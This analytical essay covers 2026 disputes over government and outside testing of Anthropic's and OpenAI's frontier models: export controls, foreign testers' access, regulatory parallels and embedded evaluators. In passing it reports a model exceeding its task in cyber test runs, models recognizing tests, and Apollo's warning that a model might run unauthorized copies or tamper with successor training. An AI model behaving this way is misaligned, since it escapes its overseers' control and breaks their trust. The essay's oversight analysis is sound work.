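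That is doubtful because a customer who uses Fable 5 sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, while the model's parameters never leave the company. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and said in 2016 that potential access to a technology did not by itself count as a release of it. The department could reply that rivals can extract some of the technology by training their own models on Fable 5's answers. The essay counters that programmers can also partly reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules on deemed exports still exempt that version.

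If the essay is right, Anthropic could lawfully have let foreign testing bodies such as AISI or ENISA keep using a model on Anthropic's servers, but sending a foreign government the model's parameters would be much closer to an ordinary export. The deepest inspections, such as those the EU's AI Office may now demand, would therefore give the US government its strongest legal reason to interfere.

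The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23. The government withdrew the order a week later, so a judge may never rule on the challenge.

### What Anthropic gave to end it

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organizations. Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations* (2026) quoted the company as saying it was still working with the government to widen access. On June 30, the Commerce Department dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), it had been unavailable for 18 days.

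In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. It also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often. The Commerce Department's testing center tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic said the center's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but the center had not published that judgment.

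Anthropic also promised that before broadly releasing any model that advances abilities relevant to national security, it would give US government partners expanded early access to the model and its safeguards. It would assign staff to work with the government's evaluators and set aside computing power for their tests. Some of this continued work that was nearly two years old. Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order that made early access voluntary, but Anthropic had strong reasons to volunteer because it had just lost its best product for 18 days.

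Lutnick wrote on social media that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*. American law does not require a company to get approval before releasing a model, but Lutnick's wording fairly described what had happened.

Access to Mythos 5 was restored more slowly. On June 30 it was available only to the approved American organizations, and Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government on access for its other partners in the United States and abroad. The Commerce Department had already withdrawn its order, so any foreign agency still without access after that date was kept out by an understanding between Anthropic and US officials or by Anthropic's own caution. Neither side published the terms of any understanding.

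### Mythos 5.1 and the British testers

On September 1 Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to selected organizations. About a week later the Financial Times reported that AISI had not been able to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, although comparable American organizations had. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing.

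Anthropic gave no public reason for leaving AISI out. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes the closest thing to one, a line in the launch announcement saying that the model was available only to "a set of US organisations" and that Anthropic was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. British officials saw the decision as a sign that American AI companies were becoming protectionist and aligning with the Trump administration, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

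AISI's accident that summer may also have contributed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of 43 test runs. Anthropic then paused some outside cyber evaluations, and AISI paused its riskiest tests until about October. But AISI was still testing some new models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. Anthropic could also have let AISI run safer tests, such as ones without internet access.

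Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, asks why Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 differently from Mythos 5, which AISI had tested even though it was also limited to American organizations. Timing may be part of the answer. AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before June 9, when nobody had yet ordered Anthropic to exclude foreigners. By September, Anthropic had been subject to the June order and had promised the US government closer cooperation.

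AISI lost its best chance to influence the product. In earlier tests, Anthropic had given government researchers unfinished versions, unreleased configurations and information about its security, and had changed its defenses in response to what they found. AISI could still use Fable 5.1, which is the same underlying model, like any other customer, but could not test it without its safeguards.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called the decision "just the start of what is to come". McBride argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years was not serious. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more capacity overall than its American counterpart. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI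 transparency concerns*, linked British worries about Washington becoming the only reviewer to the US government's refusal to publish its testing framework.

The break was short. On October 23 Anthropic and AISI simultaneously published separate reports on the summer's accident. Anthropic's November technical report on Mythos 5.2 included a section on AISI's testing, according to the table of contents in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz 2026). AISI later confirmed that it had studied a pre-release version. The section appears in the part of the report on whether the model behaves as intended, so it is better evidence that AISI regained early access than that it resumed every kind of test, including the cyber tests that had gone wrong.

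McBride's prediction therefore looks too gloomy so far. But neither Anthropic nor the British government has explained what changed between September and November, so AISI cannot count on getting access to the next model.

### OpenAI's offers to the EU

In May, while Anthropic was still withholding Mythos Preview from EU bodies, OpenAI offered the European Commission a new model that could also find and exploit software flaws. George Osborne, who had announced the Alan Turing Institute in 2014 when he was Britain's finance minister and now worked for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission with the offer. He said the company had also begun contacting member states and wanted to help protect Europe's institutions, utilities and other important infrastructure.

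The offer was good publicity for a company whose main rival was refusing the same request, but it seems to have produced results. On September 10 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). He said the agency had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. ENISA had OpenAI's newest model within about a week of its release, but had waited three months for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had replaced with Mythos 5.1 nine days earlier.

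The difference may be smaller than it looks, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra to the public. If ENISA received only the ordinary version, it got little more than a paying customer could get. Mythos 5, with its looser safeguards, would be more useful for studying attacks. No law required either company to give ENISA anything, and the Commerce Department could send OpenAI the same kind of letter it sent Anthropic.

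### Why need was not enough

Technical skill explains the first round of access fairly well. In April AISI had a large and experienced team and got the model, while the BSI and the AI Office did not. But skill does little to explain why Anthropic left AISI out in September, when AISI was just as capable. The Decoder's advice that Europe should build a stronger testing body is good, but Anthropic could leave that body out too.

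Being a US agency didn't guarantee access to Anthropic's model either. CISA waited two months while the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing center used it. The government had enough power over Anthropic to make it withdraw a product within hours, but didn't use that power to get CISA access, possibly because it didn't want to. The government was also cutting CISA back, so the agency could hardly expect Anthropic to put it first.

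The Commission had warned in May that it would ensure it got Mythos "if needed" once the AI Office could enforce the law in August. ENISA got access less than six weeks after those powers took effect, so the threat may have helped. But Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, and the power to demand a model belongs to the Commission, not to ENISA. Anthropic had also agreed to give ENISA access before anyone in Brussels could compel it to, and the June order disrupted that plan.

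Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said in response to the Mythos 5.1 decision that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. A British law requiring tests before a model is sold in Britain might have secured AISI's access to Fable 5.1, which Anthropic sells there. It would have helped much less with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to organizations in the United States.

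## Whether regulators can oversee what they cannot build

Making tests mandatory, as Newton-Rex proposed, would help only if the testers could learn enough from them. There is a simple argument that public bodies cannot:

1. To oversee an AI system, a public body must know what the system can do.
2. People get that knowledge mainly by building such systems.
3. Public bodies do not build frontier models.
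4. Therefore, public bodies cannot oversee frontier models.

Public bodies do not build frontier models. Oversight usually requires knowledge of the product, although a court can make a company pay for damage even if nobody in government understood the product beforehand. It is more doubtful that regulators must build models to get that knowledge. A lab learns things that no customer could, both from failed experiments and from its own staff's use of a model. But a government may be able to demand that knowledge by law or produce its own with tests, and governments have done both for decades in industries whose products they do not make.

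### Drugs, aircraft and banks

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not develop the drugs it approves. The company seeking approval has to show that its drug is safe and effective, normally in trials that assign patients at random to the drug or to a comparison treatment. The company submits data on individual patients in a standard format, so the FDA's statisticians can redo the analysis.

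In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had just joined the FDA, reviewed an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Kelsey thought the safety evidence was weak and kept asking for more. Under the law of the time, a drug could go on sale if the FDA did not object within 60 days, but each of her requests restarted the 60 days. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. Kelsey did not need to know how to develop a sedative to recognize that the evidence was poor, and the law kept the drug off the market while she waited for something better.

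Drug trials have limits even when everybody is honest. If *n* patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the trial rules out only rates above about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. A clean result in 3,000 patients is therefore compatible with a side effect in one patient in a thousand, or 10,000 cases if ten million people take the drug. This is one reason regulators keep collecting reports of harm after approval.

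The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies much more on the companies it regulates. It has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do checks on its behalf. Under rules adopted in 2005, the manufacturer picks these employees and they report to its managers. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39 percent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

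Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail surface each time it activated from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

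The people who knew about the danger had built the plane, but an FAA engineer who had never built an airliner could have seen the risk of relying on one sensor, given an accurate description of what MCAS did. The FAA had delegated too much to Boeing and did not get that description, so the case supports the pessimistic argument less than it may seem to. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each manufacturer's employee chosen to do delegated work, and allowed fines for managers who interfere with them.

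The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank supervisor, keeps examiners permanently inside the largest American banks, where they have a legal right to see records and question staff. The banks pay for this through compulsory fees but cannot choose or remove the examiners.

Close contact with firms can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it is supposed to control. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, reviewed bank supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. One employee told him that it had taken three weeks in the job to see "capture" set in. Supervisors can also find a problem and fail to get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from the Federal Reserve, about three times as many as similar banks had.

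| US industry | Power to intervene early | Standard tests | Regulator's staff | Cost of failure to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | FDA can block human trials and sales | Randomized trials | Doctors, statisticians, chemists | Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion over the painkiller Vioxx |
| Aircraft | FAA can refuse to certify a design | Set engineering and flight tests | Engineers and pilots, plus manufacturers' employees | Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion over the 737 MAX |
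| Large banks | Supervisors can restrict business and remove executives | Accounting rules, stress tests | Resident examiners | Shareholders can lose everything |
| Frontier AI | Mostly voluntary, apart from emergency export controls | None generally accepted | One small testing center, plus intelligence agencies | Few court rulings so far |

In the first three industries, regulators learn what they need from tests and records that the company must provide, so regulators do not always have to be able to build what they oversee. But all three regulators do need staff who understand the product well enough to notice what is missing, and they hire some of them from the industry.

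### What is different about AI

No test of AI is as well established as the randomized trial is for drugs, and recent models often recognize that they are being tested, which a drug cannot do. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the state of the science and the independence of the people doing it. The limit of 3/*n* also applies to AI tests, but only if the model behaves the same way in real use as it does in tests.

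AI models also change much faster than drugs or aircraft. Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in 2012 and got approval in 2017. Anthropic announced four Mythos models between April and November 2026, about ten weeks apart. If a test took a year to design and run, few people would still be using the model by the time it was finished. Banks are a better comparison, since their risks also change from week to week. Bank supervisors deal with this by working on site instead of inspecting a finished product.

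Finally, labs use their strongest models internally before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, adds that an AI system inside a lab might run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. Much also depends on the lab's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone.

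Only one of these differences, the weakness of the tests, clearly favors the pessimists. Early use of models inside the company mainly reflects a gap in the law. A drug company has to file its plans with the FDA and wait 30 days before trying a new compound on people, and the agency can stop the trial during that time. Test pilots also need the FAA's permission to fly an experimental plane. Legislators could write a similar rule for powerful models inside labs, though the EU's law generally exempts research before a model goes on the market.

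### METR inside Anthropic

Outsiders have started to work inside the labs under private agreements. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and compared the evaluators to bank supervisors. He said Anthropic would do so whether or not its rivals followed.

Its main partner, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had already shown that an organization can find fault with a lab's safety case without building such models itself. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey. METR thought the survey had too few respondents and badly framed questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR judged the evidence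 inadequate but agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests.

METR caught errors in statistics and reasoning, and did not need experience of training a frontier model to do so. But it was checking a case Anthropic had written, using material Anthropic had chosen to share. It is harder to find something a lab has overlooked or wants to hide, which is the main reason for working inside the lab.

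On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's team had begun to get employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in the company's offices, using its equipment. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

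Three weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

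Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how a lab speeds up its research would help every competitor. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were quite unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. The report still raised concern that labs were close to using AI to build stronger AI without human help, and led to calls for regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

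Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it is too small and too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would probably have to give up the audit.

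METR can best answer the charge that it is too close to AI companies by pointing to its record, including its criticism of Anthropic in May. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR also takes no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Both are valuable, and an evaluator would struggle to work without them. Social ties are also hard to avoid in such a small field.

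The objection that outside evaluators lack legal authority has no good answer. A bank that threw out its examiners would break the law, but Anthropic could end METR's access at any time and break only a public promise. That promise has some force because the company would have to explain breaking it, yet Anthropic never publicly explained why it left Britain's AISI out of its tests of Mythos 5.1.

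### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-like access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, announced agreements with four organizations, each covering a different subject.

| Assessor | Subject | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
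| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results | METR sets priorities within the chosen run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior | Six weeks, one report, no pay |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some published |

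Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most complete account of the conditions placed on an outside assessor. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access as the work goes on, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request the removal of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will examine at least one of them.

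This last restriction is the most serious, because internal models are a major reason for sending evaluators inside. If Transluce found that such a model had deceived its testers, the public could not learn of it from the published report. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version and hears disputes about access and redactions, but no public official has to see the report.

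Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An assessor who can read such messages may find a problem that nobody thought to mention. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

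Under Apollo's unusual interview terms, if an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that it may report OpenAI's refusal to confirm a claim, and that OpenAI may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors, but it also gives the company a say over the testimony most likely to embarrass it. Employees may talk less freely if they know their employer will hear what they said.

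Mowshworitz considers all four organizations good choices and is pleased that OpenAI did this without being forced, but thinks the program falls short of Altman's promise. That seems right. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September paper from the research organization GovAI, recommends a considerably stronger arrangement, with continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. A six-week visit is closer to an inspection than to resident supervision. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

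Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly give software companies such a delay, which makes sense when criminals could exploit the flaw. The delay is harder to defend when assessors find that the company broke one of its own safety rules, since publishing that would put nobody at risk.

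### Who chooses and pays the examiner

METR and Transluce avoid one conflict of interest by refusing payment, but a whole industry can hardly work unpaid. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from the inside. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. That is an average of at least $200 million a year each, more than twice the budget of Britain's AISI. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a general interest in customers trusting the models.

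Anthropic concedes part of the objection. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said pooled or government funding would be better.

Suppose an evaluator earns $10 million a year from a lab and thinks a harsh report would raise its chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points. The harsh report then costs it an expected $3 million a year. Even an evaluator that isn't corrupt can respond to this incentive by giving the lab the benefit of the doubt on close calls. If someone other than the lab chooses the evaluator and pays it a fixed fee, a harsh report no longer carries that expected loss.

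The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would set minimum standards, accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign auditors to labs. The proposal compares this to the auditing of public companies, where an independent board under government oversight supervises the auditors. The clearinghouse would go further, though, because public companies in the United States still hire their own audit firms.

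A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat supports assigning auditors this way. Factories there used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution. In the trial, which Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013, some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might repeat the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The trial changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of assignment. Chimney smoke is also much easier to remeasure than the chance that a model will deceive its developer.

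Joining the clearinghouse would be voluntary, so the lab with the most to hide could stay out unless customers or insurers insisted. Random assignment also requires many auditors, and only a handful of organizations can now do this work. If two of the three qualified auditors have recently worked for a lab, the clearinghouse can assign only the third. The federation reasonably expects steady fees to attract new firms, but that would take years.

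The federation prefers private auditors partly because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse that accredits and assigns the auditors would itself be federal, so an administration that wanted a favorable result could pressure it, much as critics fear it might pressure the Commerce Department's testing center. Private auditors would at least be harder to silence than civil servants if they had the right to publish.

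### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* went beyond voluntary agreements and outlined a law that would require frontier labs to assess their risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators. The government could block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

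This would remove the weakness that Gyges identified, since a lab could no longer send its evaluators away. The waiting period also deals with use inside the lab, which a pre-release test comes too late to catch. Sixty to 90 days is short compared with drug regulation, but it could noticeably slow a leading lab, since Anthropic has been announcing a new Mythos model about every 70 days.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The charge has some basis in economics, because much of the cost of complying with such a law is the same for a large company as for a small one. A cost of $20 million a year would equal 0.4 percent of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, but 14 percent of what the Chinese company MiniMax spent. A leading lab might gladly pay that to discourage smaller rivals.

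Congress could limit the burden on smaller firms by applying the heaviest duties only above a high level of spending or model capability, or by paying for smaller firms' evaluations from a common fund. The waiting period would hurt the leading labs most, because they have the strongest models to use for research. Amodei may still hope that the law will suit Anthropic, but legislators can judge each provision by its effects, and GovAI and the Federation of American Scientists, which are not labs, have also called for stronger outside examination.

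Labs may have more influence over the details of a law than over whether it passes. For now, the only working examples of embedded evaluation are the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated for themselves. A legislature in a hurry might copy their terms, including the company's right to approve evaluators, remove evidence or keep results about internal models out of public reports. It could instead start from bank supervision, where examiners report to the state and banks have no say in who examines them.

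Even a good law would leave officials with difficult decisions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings do not affect decisions about development, and proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims made by the developer. That would give officials something definite to act on, but they would still have to decide whether a doubtful claim justified stopping a training run, probably within weeks and with evidence as ambiguous as what METR saw at Anthropic. A government can pay others to collect that evidence. If nobody on its own staff can judge it, however, the evaluators or the lab will in practice make the decision.
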